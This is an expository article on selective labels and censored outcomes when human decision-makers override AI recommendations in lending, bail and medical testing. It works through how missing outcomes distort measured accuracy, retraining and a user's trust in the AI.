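# Censored outcomes when users override AI recommendations

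## Which outcomes go unseen when a person overrides an AI

Suppose a lender's AI system recommends approving a loan application, but a loan officer declines it. The applicant never receives the money, so they can neither repay it nor default, and nothing that happens afterwards will show whether the officer prevented a loss or turned away a good customer. Statisticians call an outcome censored when something prevents people from observing it, as the officer's decision does here.

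Censored outcomes occur when a person makes the final decision after receiving an AI's advice and one of the available decisions prevents the result from happening or being recorded. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loan requests, school and job admissions, health care and criminal justice as settings where decision-makers learn outcomes only for the people they accepted. The AI in such settings can be anything from a large language model to a formula that adds up points. Outcomes are the main evidence on whether users should follow the advice. When some are missing, the AI's measured accuracy can differ from its real accuracy, and users judge it only by the cases with known outcomes.

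### The basic terms

An override is a final decision by a person that differs from what the AI recommended. Banks have tracked overrides for decades. *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for examining credit card lending, distinguishes "high-side" overrides, where staff refuse an applicant who scores above the cut-off, from "low-side" overrides, where they approve one who scores below it. The high-side override rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank refused, and the low-side rate is the share below it whom the bank approved.

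Many settings have no score, so plainer names are useful. In an override to refuse, the AI recommends acting and the person does not act. In an override to approve, the AI recommends against acting and the person acts. "Acting" means taking the step being decided on, such as granting a loan, releasing a defendant, ordering a test, or starting a treatment.

People often override an AI because they have information it lacks. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give the example of a lender whose staff reject an applicant with a County Court Judgment (a British court order over an unpaid debt) although the scoring model, which has no access to that fact, predicts repayment. Unrecorded factors like this one affect the outcome and are seen by the decision-maker, but are missing from the data. They make it risky to assume that a refused applicant would have behaved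 like an approved one with the same score.

A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened under the decision that nobody took. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) expresses the idea in potential-outcomes notation, and *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) applies it to lending. Let *d* = 0 stand for granting the loan and *d* = 1 for denying it. Applicant *i* then has two potential outcomes, *Y*ᵢ(0) and *Y*ᵢ(1). *Y*ᵢ(0) equals 1 if the applicant would default and 0 if the applicant would repay. *Y*ᵢ(1) is always 0, since nobody defaults on a loan they did not get. The lender makes one decision, *D*ᵢ, and sees only *Y*ᵢ(*D*ᵢ). A lender who denies the loan therefore never sees *Y*ᵢ(0), which is whether the applicant would have defaulted.

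This notation relies on the assumption that the outcome depends on the decision, not on who made it or what advice they received. Under this assumption, the outcome of a loan approved by an officer is also the outcome the loan would have had if software had approved it. The assumption would fail if, say, a judge told a defendant what the software had recommended and the defendant behaved differently as a result.

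Trust is the user's belief about how good the AI is, while reliance is how often the user follows it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies with human subjects, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and points out that someone who thinks little of a system may still have to rely on it. Calibrated trust matches how accurate the AI is on the cases in question. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Both definitions assume that somebody can find out whether the advice was right. Researchers can do this in an experiment with prepared questions because they have the answers, but nobody can observe whether the applicant whom the loan officer turned away would have repaid the loan.

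### The four cases

With two possible recommendations and two possible decisions, every loan application falls into one of four cases.

| AI recommends | Person decides | Name of the case | What the lender later sees | What the result reveals about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Agreement to approve | Repayment or default | Whether the recommendation to lend was sound |
| Approve | Decline | Override to refuse | Nothing | Nothing |
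| Decline | Approve | Override to approve | Repayment or default | Whether the warning was right |
| Decline | Decline | Agreement to refuse | Nothing | Nothing; an error that AI and person share stays hidden |

The two kinds of override therefore provide very different evidence. Lending against the AI's advice tests its warning. One repaid loan does not refute the warning, since the AI may have put the chance of default at only one in three, but a long run of such loans will show whether the warnings predict default. Declining against the AI's advice does not test that advice, however often it happens. An officer is neither corrected for turning away a reliable borrower nor credited for spotting a fraudulent application.

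D'Amour encountered this asymmetry as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its microlending. Human officers had made the real decisions, and the model scored the same applications afterwards. When officers had approved a loan that the model predicted would default, the repayment records showed whether the prediction was correct, but when they had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

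The visible and hidden errors also harm different people. As D'Amour notes, a loan that goes bad hurts the lender most directly, while a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant. A lender that learns only from its own records will therefore see its bad loans far more clearly than its wrongful refusals.

An officer who declines an applicant on the AI's advice never sees what would have happened if the applicant had been approved, and the same is true of an officer who declines against the AI's advice. Cases where the officer and the AI agree are easy to overlook because no dispute draws attention to them. If the AI was wrong about the applicant, the officer has over-relied on it and will never find out.

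The distribution of cases across the four cells varies by setting. Ben-Michael and colleagues report the counts from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to free arrested people on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. For a random subset of hearings, the judge received a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores a person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. In the 948 cases where the judge saw the recommendation, the judge granted a signature bond as recommended in 543 and demanded cash bail as recommended in 173. The judge granted a signature bond against the recommendation in 162 cases and demanded cash bail against it in 70.

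About 70 percent of the judge's overrides tested the formula's warning by giving a signature bond to someone for whom it had recommended cash bail. This is because the formula tended to be harsher than the judge. Had it been more lenient than the judge, most overrides would have imposed cash bail, leaving the outcome under a signature bond unknown. That outcome is missing for 243 people, about a quarter of the total. Judge and formula agreed on cash bail for 173 of them, more than twice the 70 for whom the judge imposed it against the formula's recommendation.

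### Why the outcome is missing

Bail is less clear-cut than lending because some people pay the cash bail and go free. The court then sees whether they come back, but not whether they would have come back with no money at stake. Outcomes go missing for different reasons, and whether anyone can recover them depends on the reason.

Some outcomes can occur only if a particular action is taken. Repayment is the standard example, since a loan that was never made cannot be repaid. Similarly, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) observes that some child welfare outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for families whose cases staff have screened in for investigation. After a refusal, one can at best find a stand-in for the missing outcome. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) did this for credit by following the credit reports of both approved and rejected applicants. More than 90 percent of the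 applicants had at least one loan product on their report, and the rejected ones had higher default rates across products. This is useful evidence about the applicants as a group, but it does not show whether a particular applicant would have repaid the loan that the officer declined, since other loans differ in size, price and purpose.

In other cases the outcome already exists, but nobody checks it. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only when a blood test for prostate-specific antigen comes back above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. A man below the threshold may still have cancer, but without a biopsy his doctor has little evidence either way. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses this example to explain verification bias, the distortion that arises when a test result determines which patients have their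 true condition checked. A doctor who declines to order a biopsy that an AI recommends also leaves the patient's condition unverified.

When an outcome is unseen only because nobody checked, a later check can still reveal it. In the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, untreated men had a biopsy at the end of the study, even if their antigen levels were low. According to *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer*, the trial's results suggest that about 15 percent of men with a level below 4 and a normal physical examination have prostate cancer, and the trial found no level low enough to rule the disease out. Without the biopsies, these cancers would have looked like correct negative results until symptoms or a later test revealed them.

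Later follow-up sometimes reveals what happened after a person overrode an AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used the records of 50,000 women from two British screening centres, all with long-term follow-up. An AI tool replaced the second of the two people who normally read each scan, and human readers arbitrated cases where needed. The arbitrators improved specificity by rejecting false alarms, but they also overruled the AI's recommendation to recall some women whose cancers were found between screening rounds or at the next round. This evidence is imperfect, because a tumour found at the next round may not have been detectable at the time of the disputed scan.

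Withholding a treatment leaves a different kind of gap, because an outcome is recorded, but only for the option chosen. Suppose an AI recommends a drug and the doctor decides against it. If the patient recovers, that does not show that the AI was wrong, because the patient might have recovered sooner with the drug, and if the patient gets worse, that does not show that the AI was right, because the drug might not have helped. The asymmetry in the loan table does not hold here, since even an override to approve leaves one outcome unseen. A patient who takes a drug against the AI's advice and recovers might have recovered without it.

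A record can look complete even when the outcome in question is missing. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients hospitalized after cardiac arrest. Doctors and families had to judge whether continued life support could lead to a meaningful recovery. For 1,429 of the patients, the result of continued treatment is unknown because the hospital withdrew or limited life support or because another terminal event, such as organ failure, intervened. If a patient died after withdrawal, the file records a death, but that is the outcome of withdrawal, not of continued treatment. Some earlier models counted such patients as unable to recover. Shen and colleagues warn that a model built this way largely learns when doctors tend to stop treatment. Pessimistic predictions can then confirm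 themselves, because once treatment stops, nobody can see whether the patient would have recovered.

### Where the result arrives anyway

Demand forecasting has few, if any, of these difficulties. Suppose an AI predicts that a supermarket will sell 100 crates of strawberries next week, the planner raises the forecast to 120, and customers buy 105. The sales figure is enough to score both forecasts: the AI's was 5 crates too low and the planner's was 15 too high. The planner can repeat this comparison every week, whether or not the final forecast followed the AI's.

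The difference is that the planner's decision does not affect how many strawberries customers want. *Ground(less) Truth* makes the same distinction in general terms, separating tasks in which the decision influences the outcome from tasks in which it does not, and places selective labels only in the first group. A single job can move from one group to the other. If the planner cuts the forecast to 80, and the shop orders 80 crates and sells out by Friday, the override censors the outcome, because the till records sales of 80 crates but not the demand beyond that.

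### The name "selective labels" and the older versions of the problem

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Labels are selective when the outcome is recorded only for the cases that earlier decisions let through. D'Amour credits the term "selective labels" to Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, who introduced it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) with the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. Lakkaraju and colleagues were especially concerned with unrecorded factors that influence both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. A closely related term, one-sided feedback, describes the same situation from the side of the decision-maker, who receives feedback after only one of two possible decisions.

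Lenders had known the problem long before under a different name. Kozodoi and colleagues cite work on it from 1993 onwards. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, another chapter of the 2007 manual, describes the usual response, "reject inferencing". The people who build a scoring model make assumptions about how refused applicants would have performed and add them to the data as good or bad accounts. According to the chapter, lenders guess because it would cost too much to lend to people they would otherwise refuse just to improve a model. Data from lenders who did approve some loans at random are therefore rare. Apart from their own sample, Kozodoi and colleagues know of similar data only in a handful of studies by Banasik and Crook.

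Medical researchers were also slow to notice how often their own procedures hid the outcomes they needed. For example, heart specialists usually send patients for coronary angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the arteries, after an abnormal exercise stress test and seldom after a normal one. The data therefore tend to omit disease that the stress test misses, a problem known as verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* describes several reviews of the diagnostic literature. In one, Greenes and Begg examined 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26 percent had verification bias that the investigators had not recognised. Another review found the bias in 31 of 33 studies on diagnosing coronary artery disease.

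## How missing outcomes distort measured accuracy

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The AI recommends approving 700 and declining 300, and loan officers make the final decisions. Because the example is invented, it can include how the loans that officers refused would have turned out, which no real lender knows.

### One thousand applications

| AI recommends | Officer decides | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Does the lender see the outcome? |
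|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 560 | 504 | 56 | Yes |
| Approve | Decline | 140 | 119 | 21 | No |
| Decline | Approve | 60 | 42 | 18 | Yes |
| Decline | Decline | 240 | 120 | 120 | No |

The AI is right about an applicant if it recommends a loan to someone who would repay, or advises against a loan to someone who would default. The lender can check this only for the 620 people who received a loan. Among them, the AI was right about 504 people who repaid after it recommended a loan and 18 who defaulted after it advised against one. That is 522 out of 620, or 84 percent. It was also right about 119 + 120 = 239 of the 380 people who did not receive a loan, so across all 1,000 applicants it was right about 761, or 76 percent.

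Nearly all of this 8-point difference comes from the 240 applicants whom the AI and the officers both turned down, since the AI was right about only half of them. The 140 applicants whom the officers refused by overriding the AI hardly affect the figure, because the AI was right about 85 percent of them. If the lender learned only their outcomes, measured accuracy would stay at 84 percent.

The officers' record is misleading in a different way. The lender can check only 60 of their 200 overrides, the cases in which they lent against the AI's advice. Of those borrowers, 42 repaid, so the officers appear to be right in 70 percent of their overrides. But only 21 of the 140 applicants they refused against the AI's advice would have defaulted, so the officers were right in 63 of the 200 overrides, or 31.5 percent.

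The same records therefore make both the AI and the decisions to overrule it look better than they are. The officers' final decisions were right for 687 applicants, while the lender would have been right for 761 if it had followed the AI every time. A manager reading the records could still conclude that the AI is good but the officers know when to ignore it.

These counts treat all mistakes as equally serious. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan may be wise to refuse someone with an 85 percent chance of repaying, so the share of correct decisions does not measure profit. Accuracy still matters for regulation. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) note in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, and that a figure based only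 on observed outcomes may overstate a system's performance.

### Why the records cannot settle the matter

A real lender does not know that 119 of the 140 refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose the officers were much better judges and only 56 would have repaid. They would then have been right about 84 of those refusals and 42 of the loans they made against the AI's advice, or 126 of 200 overrides (63 percent). Overruling the AI would have been a good policy, but the lender's records would be the same as before.

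The next table varies the number who would have repaid and leaves everything else alone.

| Of the 140, how many would have repaid | Officers right, visible overrides | Officers right, all overrides | AI right, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 70% | 21% | 78.2% |
| 119 | 70% | 31.5% | 76.1% |
| 82 | 70% | 50% | 72.4% |
| 56 | 70% | 63% | 69.8% |
| 0 | 70% | 91% | 64.2% |

The top and bottom rows give the worst-case bounds on the officers' success. If all 140 applicants would have repaid, every refusal was a mistake and the officers were right in 42 of 200 overrides, or 21 percent. If none would have repaid, the officers were right in 42 + 140 = 182, or 91 percent. In general, if there are *v* visible overrides, of which *r* were right, and *h* hidden ones, the true success rate lies between *r*/(*v* + *h*) and (*r* + *h*)/(*v* + *h*). The bounds differ by *h*/(*v* + *h*), the hidden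 share of all overrides, which here is 140/200, or 70 percentage points.

The bounds on the AI's own accuracy also depend on the 240 shared refusals. The AI was certainly right about 522 applicants, and it may have been right about between none and all of the 380 whose outcomes are hidden. Its accuracy therefore lies between 52 and 90 percent.

If the lender processed ten times as many applications in the same way, its figures would fluctuate less, but the bounds would still be 21 and 91 percent. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) describes two predictors that no amount of such data can rank. One always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and outcomes are visible for a quarter of the population, half of them 0 and half 1. Both predictors are wrong in exactly half of the visible cases. If every hidden outcome is 0, the first predictor is wrong in 12.5 percent of all cases and the second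 in 87.5 percent. If every hidden outcome is 1, these figures swap. Liu and colleagues state more generally that, for outcomes with two possible values, any rate between 0 and 1 among the hidden cases fits the observed data unless there is some restriction on how the decision-makers chose.

Comparing the officers with the AI is somewhat easier than measuring the accuracy of either alone. When they agree, they are right or wrong together, so the 240 applicants both refused do not affect the comparison. The uncertainty comes from the 14 percent of applicants whom the AI would have approved and the officers refused. D'Amour shows that, when the two kinds of error cost the same, the range for the difference in accuracy is twice as wide as this share. This is because, if one of these applicants would have defaulted instead of repaying, the officers have one more correct decision and the AI has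 one fewer. In the example, the AI could be anywhere from 11.6 points more accurate than the officers to 16.4 points less accurate, a range of 28 points. The AI is actually 7.4 points more accurate, but the lender cannot tell which of the two is better.

The width of the bounds depends on which way people override. In the Dane County bail trial run by Ben-Michael and colleagues, only about 30 percent of the judge's overrides were towards cash bail, so the bounds on the judge's success would be about 30 points apart, less than half the distance in the loan example.

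Lending records can be far less informative. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of the accepted applicants, 169 defaulted, about 4 percent. The default rate among all applicants could therefore be anywhere from 1.7 percent, if none of the other 5,780 would have defaulted, to 61 percent, if all of them would have. The repayment records alone cannot rule out either extreme, though both are implausible. Comparing strict loan officers with lenient ones or auditing some of the refusals can narrow such bounds.

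### Why accepted applicants are a poor guide to refused ones

Assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones does not reliably correct the measured accuracy. Of the applicants whom both the AI and the officers approved, 90 percent repaid. Applying this rate to the 140 overrides to refuse gives 126 who would have repaid, and a success rate for the officers of 28 percent. This is close to the true 31.5 percent. But the calculation would also give 28 percent in the scenario where only 56 would have repaid and the officers were right 63 percent of the time, because it uses only the visible records, which are the same in both cases.

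The assumption is less accurate for the 240 shared refusals, even with the original numbers. Of the 60 people who received a loan against the AI's advice, 70 percent repaid. Applying that rate to the 240 gives an estimate of 168 who would have repaid, but the true number is 120. The estimate is too high because the officers had picked out the better risks among the applicants the AI rejected.

Two conditions would make the remedy work. To state them, let *X* be the features on record for an applicant, and keep the earlier notation, in which *D* = 0 means that the lender grants the loan and *Y*(0) = 1 means that the applicant would default if granted it. The first condition is that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features:

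P(*D* = 0 | *X*, *Y*(0)) = P(*D* = 0 | *X*)

The name is misleading, because the lender need not refuse anyone at random. It may refuse most people with low incomes, for example. The condition requires that, among applicants with the same recorded features, those who would default are as likely to get a loan as those who would repay. If so, accepted and refused applicants with the same features have the same default rate. (If acceptance did not depend even on the features, statisticians would call the outcomes missing completely at random.)

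The second condition is overlap, also called positivity:

P(*D* = 0 | *X* = *x*) > 0 for every *x* that occurs among the applicants

Every kind of applicant must also have some chance of acceptance. When both conditions hold, the lender can take the default rate of accepted applicants with each set of features, apply it to everyone with those features, and average over all applicants. Liu and colleagues show that the data then give a single answer instead of a range, provided the chance of acceptance is also not too close to zero. If only one in ten thousand applicants of some kind gets a loan, the lender must estimate the default rate for all ten thousand from that one borrower.

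Unrecorded factors break the first condition, and Kozodoi and colleagues list manual overrides of a scoring model among the causes. Features the lender once used but no longer can, for example because of new privacy rules, have the same effect. In the invented example, if the AI's recommendation is the only recorded feature, the condition fails for both groups. Among applicants the AI approved, 90 percent of those who got a loan would repay, compared with 85 percent of those who did not. Among applicants it declined, the figures are 70 and 50 percent.

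If officers overrode the AI arbitrarily, the refused applicants would resemble accepted ones with the same features, and it would be safe to estimate the missing outcomes from those accepted applicants. It is unsafe when officers know something relevant that the AI does not, which is the main reason for letting them override it. This makes it hard to judge whether overrides are worthwhile. The error can go in either direction, since officers who misread what they see could be turning away lower-risk applicants.

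Mansouri tested what happens when an analyst relies on the first condition but it is false. Starting with 53,367 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, all with known outcomes, Mansouri hid about 55 percent of the outcomes. The odds of staying visible were one-third as high for a default as for a repaid loan with the same features. Mansouri then compared pairs of predictive models to judge which made the less severe large errors. Assuming the hidden loans were like the visible ones produced a winner in all 120 comparisons, but the wrong one in 16. Allowing for the true difference between hidden and visible loans produced no wrong choices, but left 83 comparisons undecided.

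Overlap fails when nobody of a certain kind is ever accepted. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. They argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption when human judgement determines which outcomes are visible, because the cases that people find easiest to refuse never enter the data. A model's predictions for such cases are extrapolated from other kinds of people.

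These groups can be large. In 2012 LendingClub required a score of at least 660 on FICO, a common American credit score. Mansouri counts 390,644 applications that year, of which 180,903 (46 percent) fell below the minimum. None of those led to a loan, so the accepted borrowers include no one with a comparable score, and no method of weighting or matching them can show how the rejected applicants would have repaid.

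How an analyst handles this gap can affect which model they choose. Mansouri compared three models on the same applications by the average size of their worst 5 percent of errors. A logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults did best when the comparison used only accepted loans, but worst when it also included estimated outcomes for the rejected applicants. Those estimates rest on extrapolation, so they don't prove that the new ranking is correct, but the reversal shows that the ranking based on accepted loans alone was unreliable.

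Meeting both conditions is hard. A lender that always follows a fixed cut-off satisfies the first, because its decisions depend only on recorded features, but violates the second, because it never lends to anyone below the cut-off. Letting officers make exceptions produces some outcomes below the cut-off, like those of the 60 borrowers in the example. But officers may choose their exceptions for unrecorded reasons, which would violate the first condition. An analyst can check the second condition, overlap, by looking for groups with no accepted applicants. The first condition concerns outcomes that nobody has seen, so an analyst cannot confirm it from the records alone.

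### Verification bias in diagnostic tests

When doctors confirm diagnoses mainly in patients who test positive, verification bias distorts the two usual measures of a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, simulate a test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 60 percent each. Doctors verify 80 percent of positive results and 40 percent of negative ones. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The test flags 240 of them and misses 160. Doctors verify 192 of the flagged patients and 64 of the missed ones, so sensitivity among verified patients appears to be 192 out of 256, or 75 percent. The test clears 360 of the 600 healthy patients and wrongly flags 240.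 Doctors verify 144 of those cleared and 192 of those flagged, so specificity appears to be 144 out of 336, or 43 percent.

Verification bias usually makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, because patients with negative results are missing from the data. These patients include both the cases the test missed and the healthy people it correctly cleared.

The size of the error depends on how unevenly outcomes are checked. Arifin and Yusof reanalyse two older clinical datasets. In the first, a pathologist confirmed the diagnosis for 344 of 650 patients who had a liver scan for cancer. Correcting for the missing diagnoses lowered the scan's estimated sensitivity, the share of cancers it detects, from 89.5 to 83.6 percent and raised its estimated specificity from 62.8 to 73.8 percent. The second dataset concerns diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through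 the breast. Only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy, and the correction lowered estimated sensitivity from 78.8 to 29.2 percent and raised estimated specificity from 80.0 to 97.3 percent.

These corrected figures depend on the assumption that the decision to verify was based only on the test result, which is a version of missing at random. If doctors also ordered biopsies for women with a negative scan because of a lump, cancer would be more common among the verified negatives than among the unverified ones. The correction would then overstate the number of missed cancers, and the true sensitivity would be higher than 29 percent. Even if the assumption holds, the sensitivity estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 45 percent by one standard method.

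The loan example follows the medical pattern if a recommendation to approve takes the place of a positive test, since it usually leads to the loan that reveals the outcome. In the visible data the AI correctly identifies 504 of 546 good borrowers (92 percent), but among all applicants it identifies only 623 of 785 (79 percent). The distortion runs the other way for applicants who would default. The AI appears to identify 18 of 74 (24 percent) but actually identifies 138 of 215 (64 percent), because most of those it identified never received a loan and so never appear in the lender's records as defaulters. A lender that looked only at defaults would badly underrate the AI's warnings, even though the visible data overstate its overall accuracy.

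This bias also affects diagnostic AI. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, a review of ways to assess thyroid nodules, found that it was the most common source of bias in the included studies. Researchers could generally confirm a diagnosis only for surgically removed nodules, and they excluded nodules that doctors had decided to monitor, which were probably more often benign. According to the review, AI models trained and tested on surgical patients probably appear to perform better than they would among the patients doctors have to triage.

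### Retraining on the visible outcomes

Lenders and hospitals also use past outcomes to train the next version of their models, so the gap carries over. As De-Arteaga and colleagues explain, a model trained this way estimates how likely an outcome is for people with certain features whom a human has already let through, rather than for all people with those features. In the loan example, the model learns P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*, *D* = 0) instead of P(*Y*(0) = 1 | *X*).

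Suppose the lender retrains its AI on the 620 visible loans. Of the applicants the old AI had advised against, 70 percent of those in the data repaid, so the new model rates such people as fairly good risks. Only 162 of all 300 such applicants, or 54 percent, would have repaid. The 70 percent figure was correct for people an officer had examined and chosen. If the lender now lets the new model approve loans without this screening, it will take on many more defaults than the model predicts. Testing the model beforehand on other visible loans would not reveal the problem, because officers had screened those borrowers as well.

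A retrained model can learn a relationship backwards. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery. The training data came from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. They measured performance by the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterized patients. Among patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478 at predicting major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days, which means that patients with higher risk scores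 tended to be less likely to have such an event.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to information that doctors have and the model lacks. Doctors may well send a patient for the procedure because of an abnormal recording. They send a patient with a normal-looking recording only if something else is alarming, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal-looking recording can therefore be associated with disease. The model learns to treat it as a danger sign, which is wrong for untested patients, who mostly lack those other signs.

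The comparison is imperfect because the outcome also changed, from surgery or a stent to later cardiovascular events, but this change cannot be the whole explanation. A model trained to detect blocked arteries that usually leave clear traces on the recording scored 0.709 on the same events in the same untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal recording, scored 0.310. In a simulation, giving more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones did not prevent the reversal when the weights were based only on the model's own input. It did when the weights included the information doctors had used, but that information is often missing from real data.

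Repeated retraining can worsen the distortion, because each model's recommendations affect which outcomes are available to train the next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* shows this with a population in which everyone would repay. One feature divides the applicants into a group of 10 percent and a group of 90 percent, and the model has a single weight that determines how strongly it favours the smaller group. With any positive weight, the lender accepts only the smaller group. All of them repay, so the lender sees a perfect repayment record throughout, and retraining on their outcomes pushes the weight as high as it can go. If the model were trained on everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero, and the lender would accept all the applicants. The model is deliberately too simple to give both groups a high score, but the example shows that training on accepted cases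 can lead to a model as far from the best one as the available settings allow.

The same paper simulates 400 rounds of lending with 100,000 applicants in each. Its method, which assumes the worst about unseen outcomes within set limits, came closer to the model that complete outcomes would have produced than retraining only on accepted applicants did. Adding accepted applicants from earlier rounds made almost no difference.

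Reject inference does not reliably break the cycle either. *The price of a weak shadow variable* reports that Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that when a lender repeatedly retrains a model using reject inference, accuracy can rise while recall, the share of real positives that the model finds, collapses. If defaults are the positives and most borrowers repay, this can happen when the model predicts default for hardly anyone.

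## How belief about the AI changes when only some advice is checked

Loan officers and doctors who use an AI every day judge its accuracy from the results they see. That judgment affects how often they override it, which in turn affects which results they see next. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) used a mathematical model of this loop to study whether a person supervising an AI would eventually learn which of the two makes better decisions. They found that the person may never learn this, even with no prejudice against the AI and an unlimited number of cases.

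The paper is purely theoretical and has no participants. The numerical examples below put illustrative values into its formulas.

### The model step by step

Suppose a doctor decides, for one patient after another, whether to order a biopsy. The disease has prevalence *p*, the share of these patients who have it. The doctor and the AI each judge every patient positive or negative. The AI gives an alarm when it recommends a biopsy and an all-clear when it recommends against one.

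The AI is either better or worse than the doctor, and its type never changes. The examples use these values:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | False-alarm rate (1 − specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Doctor | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Worse AI | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The doctor knows all these figures and the prevalence, but does not know which type of AI they have. Their trust in the AI is *b*, the probability they assign to it being the better type. Each case has three steps.

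1. The doctor combines their own judgement with the AI's recommendation, using Bayes' rule, to estimate the patient's chance of having the disease.
2. If this estimate reaches a threshold *r*, the doctor orders a biopsy. The threshold reflects how harmful a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy.
3. If there is a biopsy, its result shows whether the AI was right, and the doctor updates *b*. If there is no biopsy, *b* stays as it was.

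Because the stakes are high, the doctor always chooses what seems best for the current patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the AI.

Trust matters when the doctor and the AI disagree. Let *a*₁ and *f*₁ be the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of the better AI, *a*₀ and *f*₀ those of the worse one, and *a*ₕ and *f*ₕ those of the doctor. A doctor with trust *b* expects the AI to have a sensitivity of *a*(*b*) = *b a*₁ + (1 − *b*) *a*₀, and a false-alarm rate *f*(*b*) that averages *f*₁ and *f*₀ in the same way. If the doctor suspects cancer but the AI gives an all-clear, the odds that the patient has it are

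*p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*ₕ/*f*ₕ × (1 − *a*(*b*))/(1 − *f*(*b*))

The first factor is the odds before anyone has judged the patient, the second is the effect of the doctor's suspicion, and the third is the effect of the all-clear. The more the doctor trusts the AI, the more the all-clear lowers the odds.

At *b* = 0.5 the doctor expects the AI to be as accurate as they are, so opposite judgements cancel out and the estimated risk returns to the prevalence. If the threshold equals the prevalence, as in the examples below, the doctor settles every disagreement by following the AI when *b* is above 0.5 and overriding it when *b* is below 0.5. If the threshold and prevalence differ, the doctor may switch from overriding to following at a different value of *b* for each kind of disagreement. Between those two values of *b*, the doctor orders a biopsy either only when both judgements are positive or whenever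 at least one is, depending on the threshold and prevalence. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that this middle range does not change the kind of long-run result described below.

The model also assumes that a single judgement, from the doctor or from either type of AI, is enough to settle the decision if there is no other. This keeps the threshold fairly close to the prevalence. When 10 percent of patients have the disease, an alarm from the worse AI raises the risk to 14.3 percent and an all-clear lowers it to 6.9 percent, so the threshold must lie between those two figures. The model further assumes that the doctor and the AI err independently, so a patient whom one misjudges is no harder for the other to judge.

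### Why trust in a better AI can fall

It is easiest to follow the doctor's trust on a logarithmic scale. Let

*L* = log(*b*/(1 − *b*))

where log is the natural logarithm. *L* is 0 when the doctor gives the two types equal chances and about 2.2 when they are 90 percent sure that the AI is the better type. On this scale each new piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the doctor believed before.

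While the doctor follows the AI, only patients with an alarm get a biopsy, so each result shows either a correct alarm or a false one. A correct alarm changes *L* by log(*a*₁/*a*₀), and a false alarm changes it by log(*f*₁/*f*₀). In the example, the better AI is 1.5 times as likely as the worse one to raise an alarm for a patient with cancer, so a correct alarm adds log 1.5, or 0.405. The better AI is a quarter as likely to raise one for a healthy patient, so a false alarm subtracts log 4, or 1.386.

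The average change in *L* per patient, known as the drift, is therefore

*p* × *a* × log(*a*₁/*a*₀) + (1 − *p*) × *f* × log(*f*₁/*f*₀)

where *a* and *f* are the true sensitivity and false-alarm rate of the AI in use. Suppose it is the better type and 10 percent of patients have cancer. Out of 1,000 patients, the results would on average be as follows.

| AI recommends | Cancer? | Patients | Biopsy? | Change in *L* per patient |
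|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Yes | 90 | Yes | +0.405 |
| Biopsy | No | 90 | Yes | −1.386 |
| No biopsy | Yes | 10 | No | 0 |
| No biopsy | No | 810 | No | 0 |

The 90 correct alarms add about 36.5 to *L* and the 90 false alarms subtract about 124.8. The total change is −88.3, or −0.088 per patient. The AI is correct for 900 of the 1,000 patients, yet the doctor's trust in it tends to fall as long as the doctor follows its advice.

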